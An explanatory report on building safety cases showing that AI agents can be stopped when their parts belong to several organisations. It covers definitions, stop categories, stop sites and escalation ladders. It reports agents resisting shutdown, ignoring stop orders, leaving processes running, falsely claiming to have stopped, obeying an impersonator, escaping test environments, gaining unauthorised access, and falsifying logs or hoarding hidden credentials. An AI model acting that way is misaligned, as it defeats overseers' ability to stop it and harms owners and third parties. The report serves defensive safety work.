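# Safety Cases for AI Agents That Can Only Be Shut Down Indirectly

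## Background: AI agents and safety cases

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment service, with limited human supervision. An agent can be harder to stop than a program on a laptop because its parts often run on machines and use accounts that belong to several organisations, and the person who wants to stop it may control only some of them.

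A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in British nuclear power, and since 2024 AI companies and government researchers have been trying to adapt it to AI. A safety case for an AI agent may have to show that authorised people will remain able to stop it, which depends first on what they would have to shut down.

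### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. The model runs only when called and keeps no memory of earlier calls. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) sets out the minimum needed to turn a model into an agent: memory to carry information between calls, tools that act on the outside world, and a loop. In each round of the loop, ordinary software sends the model a prompt, receives its output, executes the action specified in the output, and includes the result in the next prompt.

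That ordinary software is the agent program, which engineers mostly call the "harness", though they do not agree on exactly what the word covers. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines it most broadly, as all the code and configuration other than the model, including the browser and file system in which the agent works and the logic that starts further agents. Some authors distinguish the harness from a "scaffold", which is whatever the program assembles before the model runs: the standing instructions, the tool definitions, and the list of helper agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that in practice the program rebuilds and extends these things as it runs. This makes a stop harder to plan, because the list of helper agents may change after launch.

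*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model does all the reasoning, while the program dispatches the tool calls, stores the memory, routes messages to other agents and outside services, and logs each step. The program therefore holds the record of what the agent was in the middle of doing. The tool call, a request in a fixed format, links the model to the program. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes tool calling as the step that converts free-form suggestions into calls a machine can execute. A call may run a function, type a command into an operating system or use another company's software. It may also have to pass an approval gate, where the program waits for permission before it acts.

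Most useful tools require an account, so the program needs credentials (passwords and digital keys) to use them.

When an AI agent emails a supplier, the model outputs a few lines of text that name the email tool, the recipient and the message. The agent program reads those lines, looks up the password for the mail account, connects to the mail server and sends the message. If somebody has changed the password, the model produces the same lines but no email goes out.

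*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, builds on this point. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown has an effect only if the program executes it, as it is designed to do. But the program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account, or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

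Perez uses "the program" for what is usually a group of components: the software that runs the loop, the connectors that carry the tool calls, and the outside services that receive them. Revoking one credential leaves the others working. A program with broad permissions can also execute an output that edits the program's own files, copies a key, or starts a second program on another machine. Stopping the system then means stopping any copy too. Whether people can halt the system therefore depends on what the model produces, what the program is permitted to do, and who controls those permissions.

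Different organisations usually hold these parts. The developer trains the model and usually runs it on its own machines, which the agent program reaches over the internet, one call at a time. The deployer runs the agent for its own purposes, often on servers rented from a cloud company.

How much this matters depends on how freely the agent acts. At the bottom of Perez's scale, the system proposes each action and a person approves it, so the person can easily stop the system by no longer approving. The hard cases are near the top of the scale, where the most autonomous agents run continuously and a human can at most override them.

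### What a safety case is

The standard definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. A safety case is a structured argument and a body of supporting evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting (reported in Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*).

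A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is data, such as a test log or a design document. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim, and the context fixes which system, setting and period the claim is about. Here is a very small piece of a safety case for an agent that pays invoices:

- Claim: once staff revoke the agent's payment credential, the agent makes no further payments.
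- Argument: every payment goes through one payment service, which checks the credential each time before it moves any money.
- Evidence: the payment service's configuration, and logs from trials in which staff revoked the credential while the agent was paying invoices.

The middle line's statement that "every payment goes through one payment service" is itself a claim and needs its own support. The logs can show that the service refused payments after staff revoked the credential, but not that the agent has no other way to spend money. This is why real safety cases grow into trees, in which writers break the broad claim at the top into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check.

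Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The most familiar format is Goal Structuring Notation, which connects goals (the claims) through strategies (the arguments) to references to the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Another format is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

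Newer versions also record doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp, and adds warrants, which state what a step depends on, and defeaters, which record what could undo a claim. In the fragment above, a warrant would be that no supplier holds the retailer's card details on file, and a defeater would be the discovery that one does. The RobotCorp case concludes that someone could argue the agent is safe to deploy once the company has put the specified controls in place and collected the evidence, which is useful to know before paying for more work. It does not argue that the agent is safe to deploy today.

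*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety outright from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. The fragment's payment claim is the second kind. If the retailer switches to another payment service, the claim may still be true, but it would no longer have any support.

### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases came into use largely because of accidents. After the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and a requirement to produce a safety case. (Feakins and colleagues date the formal start of the practice to 1965.) The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to a similar requirement for the offshore industry. Cullen thought a safety case should mainly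 assure the operators themselves that they had approached safety systematically, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

The railways came next, with regulations in 1994 prompted by a fire at King's Cross underground station, a main-line accident at Clapham, and privatisation, which divided one national railway among many companies. Under these rules, the company that controlled the tracks reviewed and approved the safety cases of the companies that ran the trains. This is the closest parallel in the older industries to an agent whose parts belong to several firms. Sujan and colleagues count the arrangement as a strength, but note critics' reply that it would have been unnecessary if the railway had not been divided. Defence followed in 1996, when the Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its standard for buying equipment.

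In each of these industries, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show that it has met that goal. Older regulations instead listed the required equipment and procedures. The goal is usually to bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means the operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Setting goals lets companies handle technology that changes faster than rules do. But reviewing the operator's argument is demanding, and Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had poorly defined criteria for accepting such arguments.

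There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. The same review found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases is more effective than regulation without them. Industries adopted the practice because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet accident rates are extremely low. Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft, warned of "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), but called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. So a safety case is weak evidence of safety unless its argument holds up.

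### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) was one of the early proposals to use safety cases for advanced AI. Its version is more numerical than the Ministry of Defence's. The developer has to argue that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe during a stated "deployment window" is below some threshold, for example 0.1%, and needs a fresh assessment when the window closes. The paper defines the system broadly, as the models together with ordinary software and people. This suits the problem of stopping an agent, because a stop nearly always involves some software and a person who decides to use it.

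The idea spread quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provided a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, included safety cases in their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation earlier in the process, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Full safety cases remain what OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", because matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned.

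Safety engineers have reservations about how AI researchers use the method. Feakins and colleagues complain that the institute's template attaches evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Their larger objection is that most AI safety cases justify releasing a system that already exists, whereas in older industries the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument. This objection seems right for shutdown in particular, which can depend on design choices such as whether each of an agent's helpers holds a separate credential. A test before launch can reveal a bad choice, but engineers would still have to change the design to fix it.

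Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making the speed of AI development depend on safety cases. He says nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects commercial pressure to get weak cases accepted, so companies would continue dangerous development with approval.

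The claim that people can stop a particular agent is narrower than the claim that a model is safe. Much of the narrower claim concerns passwords, servers and payment services, which engineers know how to test. This advantage is smaller if the agent can interfere with them and sometimes does.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a retailer, B, hands its purchasing to an agent. The agent can email suppliers, place orders and pay for them. It can start up to 20 helper agents to work in parallel, and it can schedule jobs to run later. At peak it places 30 orders a minute, averaging 400 euros each.

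| Part | What it does | Who runs or holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next request, such as an order or an email | Developer A |
| Agent program | Calls the model, executes its requests, starts helpers and schedules jobs | Retailer B |
| Servers | Run the agent program | Cloud provider C |
| Credentials | Give access to email, ordering and payment | Retailer B, inside the agent program |

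One afternoon a buyer at B notices that the agent is ordering a hundred times too much of something. She revokes the payment credential and no more money leaves the account, so the three-line fragment is correct. But the agent can still place orders, and suppliers who invoice later will ship the goods. Some of the helpers are partway through their own orders. A job the agent scheduled for 2 a.m. has not started, so it is not on any list of running programs. The model is on A's machines and the servers belong to C, so there she can only use the controls those companies provide, or phone them and ask.

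Every minute at peak adds about 12,000 euros of orders. How could the retailer justify saying that its staff can always stop this agent in time?

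## What it means for an agent to be interruptible

Revoking the payment credential stopped the agent's payments but not its orders. Whether the buyer stopped the agent depends on what "stopped" means, and a safety case needs a definition that a reviewer can check.

### A definition with five variables

An agent is interruptible if authorised people can pause or stop it in time and bring it to a safe state, and the agent cannot prevent them. To turn this into a claim about a particular agent, somebody has to fill in five variables. The retailer might choose these values:

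| Variable | Value for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Who may stop it | Any buyer on duty, or the finance manager |
| What stops | The agent program, its helpers, its scheduled jobs, and anything else it has started that can commit the retailer's money |
| Within what time | Two minutes from the call to stop |
| Into what state | No new orders or payments, and a member of staff has a list of every unfinished one |
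| Against what resistance | Anything the agent can do with the permissions it holds |

The claim is then that whenever a duty buyer or the finance manager calls for a stop, all of the agent's parts reach that state within two minutes. They also stay there until one of those people restarts them, whatever the agent does with its permissions.

The retailer needs to justify the two-minute limit, and should base it on how fast a faulty agent can do damage, because staff call for a stop when ordering is not normal. At peak, normal orders total about 24,000 euros in two minutes. If one order a minute were a hundred times the average value, it would add 40,000 euros each minute, over three times as much as the other 29 orders together.

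The definition counts time from when somebody calls for the stop, so it excludes the time people take to notice a problem. Perez describes a financial agent that sells off its owner's holdings faster than the owner can read the confirmations, so no person could stop it in time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that for this reason automated oversight systems may need the authority to stop agents, so the "who" in the definition can include software.

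Resistance to shutdown doesn't require a plan. Operators often set up servers to restart any program that stops unexpectedly, including an agent. A shutdown method that handles automatic restarts may still fail against an agent that copies its credentials to another machine. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so a safety case should specify which kinds of resistance the shutdown method can withstand.

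### Two other definitions

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore, and the consensus they published includes ten principles for managing AI agents. Principle 8 is interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

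The Singapore principle is broader than the five-variable definition because it includes giving the agent new directions mid-task and reversing what it has done. It is also vaguer, because it sets no time limit, leaves open whether helpers must stop too, and uses the word "safely" without defining a safe state. That is reasonable for a principle meant to cover every kind of agent, but a safety case for one agent needs the missing values. The accompanying guidance is more specific about responsibilities. Developers should build shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning, deployers should decide when to intervene, and whoever controls the machines should undo the agent's effects where necessary. The consensus lists how to retire an agent permanently, including how to end its helpers and background tasks, as future work.

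Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a mathematical definition. In their model, the agent acts, and a human who sees some of the results either asks for shutdown (H = 0) or does not. The agent then responds, and the system either shuts down (S = 0) or carries on. S = 0 requires any agents it has created to have shut down as well. U measures how well things turn out for the human, with zero as neutral. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

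- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone asks for shutdown, shutdown is certain. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where nobody would in fact have asked.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever E[U] < E[U if S = 0], given the information the human has. In words, the human asks whenever carrying on has a lower expected value than shutting down.
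- Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than neutral.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies, so the outcome is as good as shutdown. In every other case, the outcome is already at least as good. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as it would by shutting down, and caution means that shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

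Caution is required because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If nobody at the retailer could order stock without the agent, staff might leave it running even when it was faulty, because empty shelves would cost more than its mistakes.

Obedience is close to the five-variable definition, although the model does not represent time. The definition includes nothing like vigilance. An agent that sent the buyer false sales reports could be very easy to stop, but nobody would stop it because they wouldn't know anything was wrong. The retailer therefore needs a separate claim that its staff will notice trouble.

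The mathematical definition would be hard to use directly in a safety case. Vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who could specify this fully would have much less need of a shutdown instruction. Also, no real stop works with probability 1, so engineers instead estimate the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a stop fails when someone calls for it.

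### Corrigibility, oversight, containment and reversibility

Writers on AI safety use several other terms for properties that keep an agent under control. Evidence that an agent has one of these properties is often not evidence that it is interruptible.

Corrigibility concerns how the agent itself behaves when people try to correct it. Under the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, which Carey and Everitt quote, a corrigible agent must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must remain correctable as it builds new subsystems. An agent that would resist shutdown but lacks the permissions to do so is interruptible without being corrigible. Even a perfectly corrigible agent is not interruptible while the network that carries the stop command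 is down.

Human oversight means continuously supervising the agent by reading its reports, approving its larger orders and correcting its mistakes. Perez considers stopping narrower than oversight because it is a fail-safe for when ordinary supervision has failed, but also broader because a machine can stop itself and only then summon a person. He also points out that people become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs them, which is the usual situation of someone waiting to press a stop button.

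Containment limits what an agent can reach. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a separate requirement from interruptibility, and it means that each agent works inside its own restricted environment. A daily spending limit of 50,000 euros would contain the purchasing agent without stopping it. But containment makes an agent easier to stop, because there are fewer places to look for whatever it has started.

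Reversibility means that people can undo what the agent did. The Singapore principle makes this part of interruptibility, but there is a good reason to keep the two separate. Nobody can reliably unsend an email, so under that broader definition no agent that sends email would be fully interruptible, however quickly staff could stop it.

### Safe states and stop categories

Switching a system off does not always make it safe. Perez imagines an agent that has diverted electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and they take days to recover. The definition therefore requires a safe state, a defined condition in which neither the halted system nor the work it leaves behind causes further unacceptable harm.

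Engineers who build factory machines have long dealt with a version of this problem. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. According to Schneider Electric, a machine's risk assessment and functions determine which of them it needs. An agent's credentials and servers are similar to a machine's electrical power, because the agent cannot act without them.

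| Category | Machine | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power from the moving parts immediately | Revoke every credential and shut down the servers immediately |
| 1 | Use the power to make a controlled stop, then remove it | Finish or cancel the orders under way, record them, then revoke the credentials and shut down the servers |
| 2 | Make a controlled stop and leave the power on | Stop calling the model, but keep the program's memory and credentials |

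Category 0 is the fastest and does not rely on the agent program working properly. But it can interrupt a payment halfway and may erase the program's record of what it was doing.

Category 1 avoids this if someone or something can manage the winding down. If the model decides how to finish each order, the faulty component controls its own shutdown. Ordinary code following a fixed list would be better. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, describes the final step of a category 1 stop as a time-delayed disconnection. The retailer could fix that delay at two minutes, so that the agent loses its credentials even if the winding down gets stuck.

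Category 2 amounts to a pause. It suits a buyer who wants to check one strange order, because the agent can pick up where it left off. Tomašev and colleagues recommend preparing a safe way to resume in case the interruption proves unwarranted. But according to wenglor, category 2 is not allowed as a response to danger. The same rule makes sense for the agent, since its credentials still work while it is paused and a forgotten helper could use them. After a Universal Robots arm makes a category 2 stop, the safety control system keeps checking that the arm hasn't moved. A paused agent needs an equivalent, such as an alarm that sounds if anything uses its credentials.

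### Shutting down in sequence

When a chemical plant shuts down, the order of the steps matters as much as the final state. Perez explains that a refinery or reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore design the sequence in advance, and trained operators carry it out with help from automatic systems. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the control logic closes valves in a set order until the plant reaches a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are the backup if that fails.

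The purchasing agent needs a sequence too:

1. Block new helpers and cancel scheduled jobs, so that nothing new starts during the shutdown.
2. Revoke the ordering and email credentials, so that the agent cannot commit the retailer to anything more.
3. Finish or cancel the payments under way, and record what happened to each.
4. Revoke the payment credential and shut down the program and servers.

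The buyer began with the payment credential, which would have been right if the agent had been sending money to a fraudster. The best shutdown sequence depends on what has gone wrong, so the retailer probably needs more than one written sequence and a rule for choosing between them quickly.

A carefully sequenced shutdown also depends on software that can fail or be attacked. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent with permission to edit the retailer's shutdown code could do the same kind of damage.

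### Hard cases

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash mentioned that such processes would be hard to kill later, but left the two scripts running. Halting the model would not have stopped the scripts, because they ran without it.

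The retailer's 2 a.m. job raises the same problem. If it restarts the agent, the stop has failed, because the definition requires the agent to stay stopped.

An agent's own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence. Under pressure from a researcher who was not its owner, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues note that it had no means of halting its own processing. Carey and Everitt's model allows for this case because it separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself.

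Suppose a category 0 stop interrupts a payment. The payment service has taken 400 euros from the retailer's account, but the agent program went down before the confirmation arrived. No money is moving, so the agent has halted. But if staff restart it and it pays the same invoice again, the stop will have caused a loss. The retailer has not reached its safe state until someone knows that this payment is unresolved. Checking it against the bank's records may take until the next day, which is acceptable as long as the payment is on the list within two minutes and the agent stays off until the check is complete.

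If a helper keeps running on the retailer's own servers after the main agent halts, the shutdown has plainly failed. Tomašev and colleagues argue that stopping distributed work requires reliable tracking of every process an agent has started or delegated to other agents. It is harder to say where delegation ends. A supplier's own agent may go on packing goods that the retailer ordered before the stop, but it is not the retailer's helper. A useful test is whether the other agent can still make new commitments in the retailer's name. If the purchasing agent had asked an outside buying service to find and order the cheapest printer paper, that service would have to stop too. The supplier's packing agent could continue, although staff might want to cancel the order.

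The last case is an agent, Ash, that accepted a shutdown request from the wrong person. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID did not match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name. At the researcher's request, it deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and conversation records, and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues also list a system shutdown among the requests Ash complied with, but the exchange they reproduce shows it only beginning to prepare one.

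The researchers had given the agents unusually wide freedom to act. OpenClaw, the agent program they used, is not meant for groups of users who may not trust each other, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow its security recommendations. They set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not measure how often. The weakness also existed outside their laboratory. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) describes a flaw that made OpenClaw agents recognise approved users by display name, so an attacker needed only the name of one trusted person.

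If a definition required only that an agent stop when its owner asks, Ash would count as interruptible. "Who may stop it" therefore has to exclude some people as well as include others. Machine safety is mostly concerned with including people. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* explains that one person's action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop, and that the person must understand the device instantly, without instructions. Restricting access can be dangerous even with simple machines. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

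The retailer can ease this conflict by letting different people make different kinds of stop. Any employee could pause the agent, since a mistaken pause loses only a few minutes of ordering. Deleting its memory or changing its administrator should require a credential that the payment or identity system checks, and the model should have no role in deciding who is asking. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, the owner of two agents panicked and mistakenly took one down, believing that the agents were trapped in an endless conversation, when a user had been prompting them every few messages.

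## What makes shutdown control indirect

The buyer in the purchasing example could revoke the payment credential herself, but she needed developer A to stop the model and cloud provider C to stop the servers. She also did not know about the 2 a.m. job. Her shutdown control was indirect, meaning she had to act through other people, organisations or systems to stop the whole agent.

### Four features of indirect control

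Indirect control has four features, though a particular case may not have all of them:

- Divided ownership: the parts of the agent belong to different organisations.
- Delay: the agent keeps working between the moment something goes wrong and the moment the stop takes effect.
- Dependence on others' decisions: somebody else has to agree to act. If C's staff want proof that the caller works for the retailer, the stop waits until they are satisfied.
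- Incomplete knowledge: nobody has a full list of what is running.

If C gave its customers a control panel that shuts down a server with one click, nobody at C would have to decide anything, even though ownership would still be divided. Even a retailer that owned every machine could overlook a scheduled job. These problems also need different remedies. A contract can specify in advance what C must do, but the retailer needs another way to find out what its agent has started.

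Even developers may not know what their models are doing. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A vendor had given the models internet access they should not have had.

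Dependence on other people's decisions is an old problem in computer security. Perez recounts that containing the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, required antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that manage web addresses to work together. They cooperated voluntarily, and one participant later said that nobody could force a member to do anything, because the member would have left.

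### Six places to stop an agent

Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Perez identifies six stop sites, places where someone can halt a running agent. He does not regard the list as complete or as a sequence to follow.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What it leaves running |
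|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Ends new output | Requests the model has already made, which the program may still carry out |
| Tool interfaces | Deployer | Cuts the program off from a tool or service | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| Program's server | Deployer or cloud provider | Ends the program on that server | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
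| Model's servers | Developer | Ends the model's answers to requests | The program, with tool calls already sent |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds access to the chips | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying chips and not running them |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Cuts electricity to the machines | Anything running elsewhere |

Halting the agent at any of these sites does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as messages sent, orders placed or records changed. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs staff would need to identify those effects.

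For the purchasing agent, the tool interfaces are the best place to begin. Every new order has to pass through them, and the retailer can block them without asking anyone because it holds the ordering and payment credentials. But the program would still be running and might look for another way to order, so the retailer should also shut down the program's server. Stopping the model would be slower, because A would have to do it. Cutting the power would be disproportionate, since C's data centre presumably serves many other customers.

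There are places to intervene beyond the six sites. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. Perez notes that someone could have intervened in this channel too. If the retailer's 20 helpers coordinate through a shared task list, locking that list might slow all of them at once.

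Telling the agent to stop does not count as a stop site, because it works only if the model complies. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, had told her own agent not to act without her approval, but it started mass-deleting her email. She told it to stop several times, without effect, and eventually cut it off by other means.

### Levels and ladders

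*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "intervention levels" instead of sites, running from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also has narrow and broad options. At the infrastructure level, for example, an intervention owner can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

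Narrow stops cause less collateral damage but require more information. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, the retailer can stop one faulty helper only if that helper has its own credential. If all 20 helpers share a credential, revoking it also stops the other 19.

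In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) put the possible responses in order, with cutting the power last because they consider it the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
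| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies, internet exchanges, data centre operator | There are many network paths and one is missed, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
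| 6 | Disconnect it from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses machines outside the United States |

The ladder begins with detection, which does not stop the agent, and has two rungs for the network, which Perez's list does not treat as a separate site. It also adds a rough order of preference. The guide's point about narrow and broad actions complicates that order, because disconnecting one chip disrupts less than revoking a credential that a whole company uses. An operator should compare the particular actions available rather than assume that a lower-numbered rung is always less disruptive.

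Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the agent in a leased data centre. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer cannot shut the model down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also falsifies the logs it sends to the firm, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Together, these obstacles defeat the first three rungs, and the remaining ones depend on a data centre operator, network companies, a utility or the authorities.

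The most important difference from the purchasing agent is where the model runs. Developer A runs the retailer's model on its own machines and can refuse its requests, whereas the developer in the invented case has handed the model over. A safety case that relies on the developer as a backup must therefore show that the developer can still act.

Colgan and colleagues argue that many safeguards could fail together because a capable hostile system would try to make that happen, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. This is a good reason not to treat the safeguards as independent, although an invented case cannot show how likely such an attack is.

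Cutting off electricity is a weak last resort. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude in a white paper that US officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), an account of the white paper, notes that officials might eventually obtain a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more places the agent could go.

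These difficulties mostly arise when an agent's location or operator is a problem. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who thinks a global shutdown would be almost impossible but a local one is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He believes local stops could have been enough for the incidents so far. The purchasing agent is also a local case, but someone still has to identify what to unplug in time.

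### From noticing to confirming

Stopping an agent has six stages: noticing, deciding, authorising, delivering, executing and confirming. Suppose the purchasing agent starts reordering goods that are already on their way. It places 30 orders a minute, its peak rate. Each order is a normal size, and a warehouse clerk is the first to see the problem. The times below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Orders placed meanwhile |
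|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The clerk spots the repeated orders | 5 | 150 |
| Deciding | The clerk checks whether a sales promotion explains them | 3 | 90 |
| Authorising | The clerk reaches a duty buyer, who calls for a stop | 2 | 60 |
| Delivering | The command reaches the ordering service and C's control panel | 1 | 30 |
| Executing | The service refuses new orders and the servers shut down | 1 | 30 |
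| Confirming | Staff check that nothing is still placing orders | 3 | None, if the stop worked |

The agent keeps ordering for 12 minutes at 30 orders a minute, so it places 360 orders. At an average of 400 euros each, the retailer's exposure is 144,000 euros. Some of those orders may be good, but staff will have to check them all.

The retailer's definition of interruptible allows two minutes between the call for a stop and the stop itself, which covers only delivering and executing the command. Even if a stop met this limit, the agent would already have placed 120,000 euros of orders in the ten minutes before anyone called for it. Cutting the two minutes to one would prevent only 12,000 euros of orders.

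An automatic limit can save much more. The ordering service could count repeat orders and block the agent when there are too many. If it acted within three minutes of the first bad order, the agent would place 90 orders worth 36,000 euros, a quarter of the original exposure. The block would not have to wait for the clerk to notice the problem and decide what to do, or for a buyer to be found. But the retailer has to accept some false alarms, and the limit catches only the faults its designers thought of.

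Preparation can shorten the human stages too. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that people need to answer before they order a stop:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive intervention that will halt it?
- Who owns that intervention, and how can they be contacted?
- How will anyone verify that it worked?

The retailer can work out most of the answers in advance and keep them on one page, but it cannot predict where trouble will come from, so the duty buyer may have to act on a guess. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide whether to pull the lever before they have all the information. If any employee may pause the agent, a wrong guess does little harm. The clerk also would not need to find a buyer first, which would save 24,000 euros of orders.

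Confirming that the agent has stopped is easy to leave out because it adds nothing to the exposure when the stop has worked. When the stop hasn't worked, the agent may go on ordering while everyone believes it has stopped. In the July 2026 incident, the attacking agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Hugging Face could see that the attack had ended, but it had no way to check whether the agents behind it had stopped.

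### Why people leave stops unused

Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and the models found no stop in about 80% of them. That figure includes cases in which nobody could have stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while systems that caused informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop them. People also fail to use working stops that they are allowed to use.

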